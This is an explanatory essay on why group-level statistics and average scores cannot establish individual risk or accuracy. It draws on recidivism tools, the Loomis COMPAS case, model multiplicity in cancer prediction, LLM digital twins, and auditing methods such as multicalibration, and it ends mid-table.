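### Why one outcome per person is not enough

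Imrey and Dawid go further, arguing that no valid interval for a truly individual risk can come from such data. Suppose 60% of a large group reoffend. Everyone in it might have a 60% risk, or 60% might be certain to reoffend and the other 40% certain not to. If a researcher picks two people at random, the chances that both, one or neither reoffend are 36%, 48% and 16% either way. Larger samples don't help if the researcher sees only one outcome per person.

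This is the same problem as in the two districts, with each person's risk in place of each group's rate. Complete individual records don't solve it, because they show each person's outcome but not their risk.

Observing the same person's outcome repeatedly would help show whether everyone has the same risk or each person's outcome is fixed. If everyone had a 60% risk in each of five periods, independently, only about 9% of people would have the same outcome all five times, whereas everyone would if outcomes were fixed. Doctors can therefore estimate a patient's risk of migraines or epileptic seizures from that patient's own history. Nobody can do this for a rare violent crime, and it would be wrong to let someone reoffend repeatedly to find out.

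Imrey and Dawid call the risk these tools produce "individualized". It is the rate in a group chosen to match the person, and it can be precise without being the person's own risk.

Hart and his co-authors' calculation was wrong, but some of their concerns were reasonable. Hart, Michie and Cooke, in *Authors' reply* (2007), point out that people use these tools for "life-and-death decisions about individuals". A category of nine people is a poor basis for such decisions. Imrey and Dawid narrow the group intervals by fitting one smooth curve to all nine categories, which changes the interval for category 5 from 27–44% to 27–35%. The extra precision depends on the curve having the right shape. Imrey and Dawid also accept that different tools can disagree about the same person, and that a tool may not work in a new place or a later decade.

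The critics are right that a tool can be useful without settling any individual case. Categories 7 to 9 of the VRAG contain 112 people, of whom 72 were violent again. A random selection of 112 from the 618 would have included about 35 who were. But detaining everyone in those categories would have included 40 people who were not violent again, and these figures probably overstate the tool's accuracy because they come from the data used to build it. Whether detaining those 40 is acceptable is a moral question that a narrower interval would not answer.

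### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

An American court directly considered the question of group data in the case of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses the criminal file and an interview to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The sentences totalled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

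Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information about him as an individual. He could not check the score because the company that made COMPAS, Northpointe, kept its method secret. He also objected to its use of group data and of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected his appeal but required any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to carry a written warning that:

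- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify "groups of high-risk offenders", not "a particular high-risk individual".
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

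Wisconsin's corrections department explains that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even with no violent offence on record. The department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

The warning is accurate but gives judges no guidance on how to use the score. A judge also needs to know how many people with a score of 8 out of 10 reoffended, over what period, and how many of them were in Wisconsin, because the score isn't a percentage. A judge who ignores the score will still rely on a group, since the judge's impression of a defendant draws on earlier defendants, usually without any record of what happened to them.

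The ruling also bars judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Yet they may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to distinguish from using it to decide whom to imprison.

Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* points out the paradox in this reasoning. If a score is acceptable only when it doesn't affect the sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does affect the sentence, the court needs a better answer to the defendant's objections.

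Later courts have mostly avoided giving one. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017. The following year, Iowa's highest court decided three cases about a different risk tool but did not rule on the constitutional challenges because the defendants had not raised them at sentencing, according to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018). Justia's summary of one of these cases, *State v. Guise*, makes the decision look like approval of the tool, so the opinion itself is worth reading. The Michigan Supreme Court (2021) refused to hear an appeal involving COMPAS, though Justice Cavanagh wrote separately to raise questions about its use in sentencing.

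### How 59,400 models scored the same 100 patients

Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had produced his score. Even fully disclosing a model would not show whether another reasonable model would have given a different score. Model multiplicity means that several models perform about equally well overall but give the same person different scores.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much scores can differ. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, then applied them all to the same 100 patients from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. The models used the same six predictors, including age, tumour size and a blood marker. They varied in ways that reflect three sources of uncertainty:

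- **Estimation uncertainty** comes from having a limited sample. The researchers trained each type of model on 100 different random samples.
- **Model uncertainty** comes from the developer's choices. There were 33 variants, including logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees.
- **Applicability uncertainty** comes from differences in measurement and between populations. The researchers used six ways of defining tumour measurements or handling missing data, and training patients from three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö.

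That makes 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 types of model, each trained 100 times. The researchers repeated everything with larger training sets, which they made by generating synthetic patients from the real records. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it. The range covers the middle 95% of the estimates for one patient. The last column gives the share of models whose estimate for a patient is on the opposite side of a 10% risk threshold from the majority's, averaged over patients.

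| What varied | Training patients | Average AUROC | Average range for one patient | Models against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample only | 400 | 0.92 | 22 points | 6% |
| Random sample only | 10,000 | 0.93 | 4 points | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 0.92 | 46 points | 12% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.93 | 39 points | 11% |

More data almost eliminated estimation uncertainty but did little to reduce the other two sources of uncertainty. Even with 10,000 training patients, one patient's estimates covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100%. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only estimation uncertainty, so a developer who reports one from a large data set can make a risk score look much more precise than it is.

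The study somewhat overstates multiplicity in the strict sense, because the models were not all equally good. With 10,000 training patients, AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models were worse than useless for deciding whom to treat. A hospital in Leuven could also reasonably prefer a model trained on its own patients. But every model used the same six predictors, and changing those would probably have widened the ranges. Malignant tumours were common in this data (37%), and ranges tend to be smaller for rare outcomes.

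Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can improve outcomes across a population without giving reliable estimates for individuals, and they don't conclude that doctors should abandon such models. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and two models each detect 90 of them and raise the same number of false alarms. The hospital does equally well with either, but if the models miss different patients, the choice of model determines whose cancer goes undetected.

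This is a good reason for the hospital to use one of the models, but it is less reassuring to a patient. Barreñada and colleagues say doctors should consider the uncertainty when discussing treatment, and should use the model to inform the decision rather than determine it. A developer could help by training a few dozen reasonable alternative models and showing the doctor how many put the patient above the threshold. If nearly all do, the choice of model hardly matters, but if they split evenly, the doctor has a good reason to order another test.

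### Reconciling two models that disagree

When two models that predict the same outcome disagree, a developer can sometimes use the disagreement to improve them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proposes a method that finds a group of people about whom the models disagree, checks what happened to them, and corrects the model whose predictions for that group were further off.

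Suppose model A gives 200 patients a 5% risk of cancer and model B gives the same patients 15%. If patients are sent for surgery when their predicted risk is above 10%, all 200 would be sent under B and none under A. If 24 of the 200 turn out to have cancer, the true rate is 12%, so A was off by 7 points and B by 3. The developer then adds 7 points to A's predictions for this group. Both models' predictions are now above the threshold, and A's average squared error in the group has fallen by 0.07², or 0.0049.

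The procedure then looks for another group on which the models differ substantially. It must eventually stop, because each correction removes a minimum amount of squared error, which can't fall below zero. If two models' average predictions for a group are 10 points apart, for example, at least one must be off by 5 points or more. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes the underlying principle as treating individual probabilities as unknowable but falsifiable. Nobody can confirm that a patient's risk was 12%, but a developer can show that an average prediction of 5% was wrong for the patient's group.

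This seems to conflict with the finding that good models often disagree. Roth and colleagues explain that this disagreement arises because developers usually choose from a restricted family of models, such as logistic regressions. Their corrected model doesn't have to belong to that family. For example, adding 7 points to Model A's scores for one group makes it more accurate, but the result is no longer a logistic regression.

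The group has to be large enough to test the predictions. With 200 patients, the observed 12% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is precise enough to reject A's 5% but not B's 15%. Lowering B's predictions to 12% might only fit them to chance variation. The patients must also resemble those the model will score later.

Even a successful reconciliation may not help everyone. Roth and colleagues consider models that agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people. Kasey, the person in their example who faces an important decision based on one of these models, could be in the other 1%. Close agreement may also not be enough near a threshold, since predictions of 9.5% and 10.5% lead to different decisions when the cut-off is 10%. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* mentions a 2024 extension by Du and co-authors that makes the models agree on the recommended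 action too.

Agreement between the models also does not mean that their scores are each patient's own risk. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. The weather record would look the same in both. The cancer cases are like those in the second world, because each tumour is already malignant or benign when the model scores it. The 12% reflects what the doctor knows before surgery, and another scan could change it.

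Reconciling two models also requires knowing the outcomes of the people they disagree about. A developer who has only group totals could see that the models disagree about the 200 patients, but generally couldn't tell which model to correct.

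## How average scores hide failures on individuals

Even developers who know every person's outcome usually report a model's performance as one or two averages. Very different patterns of success and failure can produce the same average.

### What accuracy, AUROC and calibration leave out

Suppose a model checks scans from 1,000 patients for a disease, and 50 of them have a rare form of it.

| | Patients | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
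|---|---|---|---|
| Rare form | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 930 | 97.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The model misses 30 of the 50 patients with the rare form, more than the 25 a coin toss would miss on average. These patients count for only 5% of the average score, so the model could miss all 50 and still reach 95% by getting everyone else right. A new version could raise accuracy to 96% while detecting only 15 of them, down from 20, if it got 945 of the other 950 patients right.

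AUROC measures how well a model ranks people with the outcome above people without it. It can be high even if the model can't distinguish between the people someone has to choose from. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 patients on a routine ward deteriorate overnight, and 400 of the 1,000 on an emergency ward. A model gives every patient their ward's rate, 2% or 40%. If we pick one patient who deteriorated and one who didn't, the model ranks them correctly 59% of the time, ties them 39% of the time and ranks them wrongly 2% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.79. But the model can't help a nurse on the emergency ward decide whom to check first, because all 1,000 patients there have the same score. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

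Calibration measures whether predicted risks match observed rates, but a calibrated model may not distinguish between people at all. If 20% of borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated. A lender could use it to predict total losses but not to choose between applicants.

A calibrated score can give the same number to people with very different risks. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have a predicted default risk of 20%. Half belong to a type that defaults 5% of the time and half to a type that defaults 35% of the time, so 25 + 175 = 200 of them default, as predicted. A lender that refuses anyone with a score above 10% would turn away the 500 safer borrowers, and one that refuses anyone above 30% would accept the 500 riskier ones.

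No test on these data can reveal the types unless someone has recorded a feature that separates them. Even with such a feature, giving each type its own rate would reduce the average squared error only from 0.16 to 0.1375. A developer who looked only at the average error might think the improvement too small to matter.

### Hidden subtypes in medical images

In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed that average scores can hide failures on groups of patients in medical imaging, a problem they called "hidden stratification". One example was a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. Doctors insert chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so they had already diagnosed the patients who had one. The model did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

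The original labels recorded only whether a lung had collapsed, so the researchers had to add labels for the drains before they could measure the difference. Others have since built software that searches for such subgroups, but it can't find a type of patient who is missing from the test data. Such gaps are a risk when all the data come from one hospital. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, cite a 2021 analysis of 130 medical AI devices approved in the United States, 93 of which had not been assessed at more than one site.

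### People whom every system fails

A single system's average score also can't show whether several systems fail the same people. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 100 of the same 1,000 reliable applicants. If their errors are unrelated, about one applicant will be refused by all three. If they all buy the same credit score and use the same cut-off, all three will refuse the same 100 applicants, though each lender's error rate is still 10%.

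Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this effect:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

It equals 1 when the lenders' errors are unrelated (0.001 / 0.001) and 100 when all three use the same score (0.1 / 0.001).

They then tested whether models that share training data are more likely to fail the same people. On 1,000 German credit records, error rates were nearly identical with and without shared data, but shared data generally led to more people whom every model failed. On US census data, homogenization was clearly higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit that compares only racial groups could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

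Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of faces, models built on the same pretrained model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch.

These were benchmark experiments, not observations of a real market. The census models, for instance, predicted three different things about a person, including employment and health insurance. The measure also has to be interpreted carefully, because some cases are hard for any model, so even unrelated systems will share some failures.

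In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups and Bommasani (2023) examined deployed models on eleven datasets of text, images and speech. They found some users whom every available model misclassified.

Hiring is an obvious place to look for the problem. Bommasani and colleagues note that 700 companies relied on one vendor, HireVue, in 2021. Some applicants should be rejected everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. For the rest, model multiplicity can help, because one model may accept a person whom another wrongly rejects. A regulator would need several companies' decisions about the same applicants to find out whether that happens.

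### Predicting annotators from their demographics

Language models can make an ecological inference error more directly when asked to predict a person's answer from the groups that person belongs to. Researchers first tested this kind of prediction on annotators, the people who label text for training AI. Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and earlier studies had found average differences between demographic groups.

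In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their basic model learned from each annotator's own labels, about 22 per person. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random.

Giving the models the real groups made no significant difference. For women, the models' macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic comments, was 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63, in the same order.

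This doesn't show that demographics are useless for predicting a stranger's labels, because the basic model already had each annotator's own labels. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group rates can help when nothing better is available, and they suggest that combinations of attributes might work better than single ones.

A 2025 follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, trained large language models on five labelling tasks. Training improved the models' predictions from demographic descriptions, largely because the models learned how particular annotators behaved. They learned little about how demographics relate to labels.

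### Simulated respondents and digital twins

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a survey as though it were a person who fits a given description. A digital twin is a simulated respondent that imitates one real person, using that person's earlier answers, interviews or posts. Companies already sell both for market research.

Agreement with a group's overall answers is weak evidence of agreement with its members. Suppose 6 of 10 people answer yes to a question, and so do 6 of their 10 twins. The totals match, but they don't determine how many individual pairs agree, just as the margins of Robinson's tables don't determine the inner cells. The twins could agree with their human counterparts in all 10 cases or in only 2. Distributing the twins' answers at random would produce about 5 agreements.

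Three studies measured both kinds of agreement:

- Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then put new questions to the people and their twins in 19 studies.
- Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used twins of people from the same panel to reconstruct 12 behavioural experiments. One was on framing, which tests whether people choose differently when the same outcomes are worded differently.
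- Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models only demographic descriptions. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics.

| What was simulated | Agreement with the group | Agreement with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Twins, 164 survey outcomes | Average answers differ by 0.35 standard deviations | Correlation of 0.20 |
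| Twins, framing experiment | Effect of 0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 in people | Correlation of 0.003 |
| Respondents, US attitudes | Divergence of 0.017 | 58.9% correct (lookup table: 58.9%) |
| Respondents, values in 63 countries | Divergence of 0.037 | 27.7% correct (lookup table: 38.8%) |

The last two rows are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the four models on individuals when asked for the probability of each answer. Divergence runs from 0, when the simulated and real distributions of answers are identical, to 1.

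In the framing experiment, the twins reproduced the average effect but barely predicted who answered unusually high or low within each condition. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction, so accuracy about individuals and accuracy about averages don't guarantee each other. Wang and colleagues also asked whether twins could make up for a 10% shortfall in participants, which would have required a correlation of about 0.32. None of the experiments reached that level.

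Accuracy can make twins look much better than correlation does. In the study by Peng and colleagues, accuracy measures how close an answer is to the person's own, as a fraction of the scale:

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Full twin | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Language model with no personal information | 73.4% | 0.08 |
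| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |

A company could truthfully advertise digital twins as "75% accurate" even though a model that knows nothing about the person is almost as accurate. Peng and colleagues use an example to explain why accuracy and correlation differ. Suppose two people rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Predictions of 3 and 3 are as accurate as predictions of 3 and 5, since every prediction is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

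The simulated responses also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers, according to Chen and colleagues. These percentages are the between-group shares discussed earlier for area averages. The models answered as if nearly everyone with the same politics held the same opinion, which builds an ecological inference error into the simulation.

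The exaggeration persisted in more capable models, and the limit on group-based scores described earlier applies to any model given only people's demographics.

Average error can also hide which people a simulation fails. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and answer a personality questionnaire as each of them. GPT-4's average error for openness, scored from 1 to 5, was 0.50, but it was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Half the sample scored 4.25 or more, so a model that predicted high openness for nearly everyone would produce the same pattern. Two smaller models had an average error of only 0.47 when they were given no posts and so had no information to distinguish one person from another.

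### Better results with individual data

The most favourable evidence comes from twins built with a lot of relevant information about each person. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions withheld from the twins. With basic demographics alone, the correlation between twins and people ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, depending on the model and method. With up to 766 answers per person, it reached 0.59, and the highest accuracy was 78.8%.

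The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap between this 0.59 and the 0.20 found by Peng and colleagues. The German test questions came from the same survey as the answers used to build the twins, and covered subjects such as work, housing and migration, where one answer often implies another. The American twins answered new questions in new situations.

Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, describe similar gains in a study of 1,052 US adults by Park and co-authors. Simulations based on demographics predicted 60.4% of answers correctly, and adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 72.8%. When asked again, participants gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time, so the individual data closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulations' accuracy and people's own consistency.

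Better models may also help, though perhaps more with matching groups than individuals. In a further test on political attitudes, Wang and colleagues compared older and newer versions of three model families. The newer version matched group results better in all three, but its correlation with individuals rose in only two, and the highest correlation was 0.22. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and may do better.

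### When matching the group is enough

A pollster who wants to know what share of a country supports a policy doesn't need to know which people support it. A simulation used to forecast a population's answers should therefore be judged by how well it matches the group, and errors about who gave which answer do no harm if the totals are right. Language models can be useful for this kind of forecasting. In one large set of US experiments that Hou and Wang review, GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, although they tended to exaggerate the size of the effects.

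The pollster still has to check the simulation against real people. In another study that Hou and Wang review, simulated answers to three recent US questionnaires missed the true shares by about 12 percentage points on average. Peng and colleagues estimate that their twins' average answers were about as accurate as a survey of ten people.

Generating more simulated answers makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Suppose 45% of people would answer yes but the model answers yes 50% of the time. According to Hou and Wang, an ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true share 81% of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 11% of the time with 1,000.

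The error is citing an AI system's agreement with a group as evidence that it is accurate about individuals. Peng and colleagues mention proposals for digital twins that would negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf. A good match with national opinion gives no reason to trust a twin with any of these tasks.

Even a marketing team that only wants to target a segment needs simulated answers that are accurate for each group, not just for the population as a whole. When Chen and colleagues used models' simulated answers to identify the demographic group with the strongest views on a question, they got the wrong group in 50–72% of cases.

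### What an evaluation report should state

Hou and Wang's review includes 27 studies that compare simulated answers with human ones. Of these, 23 compared overall distributions of answers and only 6 compared individual responses. A score such as "85% agreement" could describe a person, a single answer or a whole population's distribution of answers, so an evaluation report should state which unit each score describes.

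The report should also come with case-level results, with one row per person showing the prediction, the actual outcome and details such as the hospital or lender. This is the most detailed form of disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for subgroups or single cases. An auditor who suspects a problem with the rare disease in the first example can use these rows to calculate the 40% figure in minutes, even if the developer never thought to check. If privacy rules prevent publication, the developer can give the auditor confidential access.

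The rows should include cases where the model gave no usable answer. In one test by Chen and colleagues, 85% of a small model's answers were invalid, so its accuracy on the rest meant very little.

A report on simulated people should give the correlation between simulated and real answers across individuals for each question. It should compare the simulation's accuracy with that of a model that has no personal information, a demographic lookup table and, where possible, how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. It should also show errors separately for people with low, medium and high scores. Researchers who don't have the same people's real answers can't calculate any of this, and should state plainly that they have tested the simulation only on groups.

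## Tests for errors beneath the average, and their limits

An auditor who has results for each person can look for errors that an average score hides. It makes sense to start with groups that can be named in advance and end with individuals, for whom the available guarantees are weakest.

### Disaggregated evaluation and small groups

Disaggregated evaluation needs only the rows and a column for each characteristic. The auditor calculates accuracy, or any other score, separately for women, for people over 70, for each hospital and so on. The difficulty is sample size. If a model classifies 90 of the 100 people in a group correctly, the margin of error is

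1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.059

or about 6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 860 people. With 30 people it is 11 points, and *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) concludes that a subgroup of thirty can't support a strong claim in either direction.

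Groups shrink quickly when the auditor combines characteristics. Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups and three hospitals make 120 combinations, so 6,000 patients spread evenly would leave 50 in each. Even if the model's true accuracy were 90% for every combination, the lowest measured accuracy among the 120 would typically be about 78% by chance.

The software toolbox *meval* (2025) attaches a confidence interval to every result and lets the auditor set a minimum group size. The minimum prevents false alarms but leaves the smallest groups unchecked. Lowering it doesn't help much. In simulations for a clinical audit, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that the chance of detecting a real difference fell sharply as subgroups became more narrowly defined, and that standard confidence intervals were too narrow in small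 groups. For example, if a model gets all 10 members of a group right, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while Wilson's formula gives a range of 72–100% for the model's accuracy.

The best remedy is to test more people from small groups, because a random test set contains few of them. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that random evaluation rarely detects harms to such groups. When more testing is too expensive, the auditor can use small area estimation, a survey method that supplements each group's result with information from other groups. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to AI systems.

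A simple way to estimate a small group's accuracy is to combine its own results with the overall accuracy, much like the formula for thin credit files. Suppose a model is right about 18 of 30 people in a group, and the estimate counts the overall accuracy of 90% as if it came from 60 more people. The result is (18 + 54) / 90, or 80%. This is less noisy than the raw 60%, but if the group's accuracy really is 60%, it understates the shortfall by two thirds. The auditor should report both figures.

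### Searching for the worst-performing group

Nobody can list every group that a model might fail, but an auditor can search for the worst-performing group of a given size. The search should cover only groups defined by characteristics that the auditor knows before the outcome. Otherwise, if a model is 90% accurate, the worst-performing tenth of the population is everyone it misjudged, and its accuracy there is zero.

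One way to do this is to train a second model that predicts, from those characteristics, how likely the first model is to be wrong about a person. The worst group of a given size then consists of the people with the highest predicted error rates. Suppose the auditor finds that the error rate is 60% for 50 of 1,000 people, 20% for another 150 and 5% for the other 800:

| Size of group, as a share of the population | Highest error rate for any group of that size |
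|---|---|
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 10% |

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) develops a method for estimating such figures and a certificate that gives the size above which every group meets a chosen standard. For an error rate of at most 15%, that size is 50% of the population here, so the certificate doesn't cover the 5% of people whom the model gets wrong more often than not.

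A search finds groups that scored low by chance as well as groups the system serves badly, so the auditor must retest each one on new people. In the example with 120 combinations, the group that scored 78% would score 90% on average in a retest. But a retest on 50 people has a margin of error of 8 points. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) points out that splitting the data into training and test sets does not reduce this noise, and the group usually has even fewer members in the test set.

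Fixing a weakness can be harder than finding it. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several training methods meant to help the worst-served patient groups, and none consistently beat ordinary training. Collecting more informative data about a poorly served group, or sending its cases to a human, may work better.

### Multicalibration

A risk score also needs testing for calibration within groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a model multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated in every group on a list at the same time. The groups can overlap. Their algorithm both tests for this and corrects the model:

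1. Start with 50% for everyone, or with an existing model's predictions, and sort the predictions into narrow bands.
2. Choose a group and a band, such as renters with a predicted default risk of about 20%. Skip it if it contains too few people.
3. Compare these people's average prediction with the share who defaulted. If the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance, shift all their predictions by the gap, keeping them between 0 and 100%.
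4. Do the same for every other group and band, and keep going until a full pass makes no corrections.
5. Give everyone in a band the band's average prediction.

Suppose a lender's model gives 1,000 borrowers a risk of 20%, and the list contains three groups: everyone, renters and people under 30.

| | Borrowers | Actual default rate | Initial score | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
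| Renters under 30 | 200 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Renters 30 and over | 200 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Owners under 30 | 200 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Owners 30 and over | 400 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

In the first pass, renters default at 30%, so all their scores rise to 30%. The borrowers under 30 who now have a score of 30% are the young renters, and they default at 40%, so their scores rise again. This leaves older renters with a score that is too high, which the second pass corrects. By the end, the scores are right for all four combinations, although the list included none of them.

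Like the method for reconciling two models, the process must stop because every correction removes at least a set amount of squared error. Multicalibration therefore sacrifices almost no accuracy, but it can require a lot of data. In the worst-case guarantee, adding groups to the list barely raises the number of people required, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45.

The algorithm can miss large errors in groups that aren't on its list. Suppose the four combinations of age group and renting or owning were equally large, and young renters and older owners defaulted at 35% while the other two defaulted at 5%. Renters, people under 30 and borrowers as a whole would all default at 20%. The algorithm would therefore leave a score of 20% for everyone uncorrected, although it is 15 points off for every combination. Adding "renters under 30" to the list would fix this.

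### Does multicalibration help in practice?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested multicalibration post-processing on models ranging from decision trees to language models, in 40,000 experiments on eight data sets. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too, and post-processing mainly helped models that were not well calibrated. Ordinary calibration, which needs no list of groups, was sometimes enough. Post-processing also uses data that could have gone into training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that on some benchmarks, ordinary calibration produced better multicalibration than splitting the data between training and post-processing.

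Newer methods look better, including one that Meta uses on hundreds of models, described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). Developers list characteristics instead of groups, and decision trees find the combinations where the scores are too high or too low. On 11 public data sets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average across a very large collection of groups, compared with 10% for a standard calibration method and 1% for the 2017 algorithm. When error was measured on short lists of groups, which only the 2017 algorithm was given, that algorithm's reduction rose to 36%, compared with 54% for MCGrad.

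In live tests at Meta, the multicalibration method MCGrad beat a simpler calibration method on 24 of 27 models. This is good evidence that multicalibration doesn't have to harm a product, but the tests measured overall performance, so they don't show how much any group gained. An auditor should first measure calibration by group, try ordinary calibration if the results are poor, and multicalibrate only if gaps remain.

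### Comparing two versions of a model

A developer who replaces a model usually reports that average accuracy has gone up. Suppose it rises from 90% to 91%, and let b be the percentage of people whom the old version judged correctly and the new version misjudges. The reported accuracies fix the totals in this table, and the totals fix everything else except b:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
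|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 90 − b | b | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 1 + b | 9 − b | 10 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so b lies between 0 and 9%. These are the Duncan–Davis bounds again, with model versions in place of groups. If b is 0, the update helps 1% of people and harms nobody, while if b is 9%, it corrects every old error and makes an entirely new set. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, b would be 0.9 × 9%, or 8.1%.

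An auditor who can run both versions on the same labelled cases can count the cases that only the new version misjudges, instead of relying on the bounds. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these "negative flips". Their share of all cases can't exceed the new version's error rate, so *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides their number by the new version's total errors. If b is 4.5%, the old version was right on half of the cases the new version gets wrong.

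Updating a language model can produce negative flips, where the new version does worse than the old one on individual cases. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates of over 60% in some updates, with more flips when the overall gain was smaller. Rates were especially high for tasks such as summarizing dialogue, where even a slightly lower score counts as a flip. Developers can reduce negative flips during training, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method that did so on image benchmarks without lowering overall accuracy.

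The auditor should save the old version's predictions, because a vendor may withdraw that version, and check whether the people misjudged only by the new version have anything in common.

### Policies that help on average and harm some people

The same question arises when an agency uses a model to assign people to a programme, but here nobody can count. A model can score one person twice, whereas a jobseeker can't both attend a course and skip it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest possible bounds on the share of people whom such a change harms, meaning those who would have had a good outcome without the programme and have a bad one with it. If p₀ is the share with a good outcome without the programme and p₁ the share with it, then

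max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Suppose a trial finds that 50% of jobseekers find work without a programme and 55% with it. The programme could harm nobody, or it could cost 45% of people a job while helping another 50%. Kallus narrows the range by calculating the bounds separately for people with different characteristics and then averaging them. Here are invented figures for two equally large groups:

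| | In work without the programme | In work with it | Share harmed |
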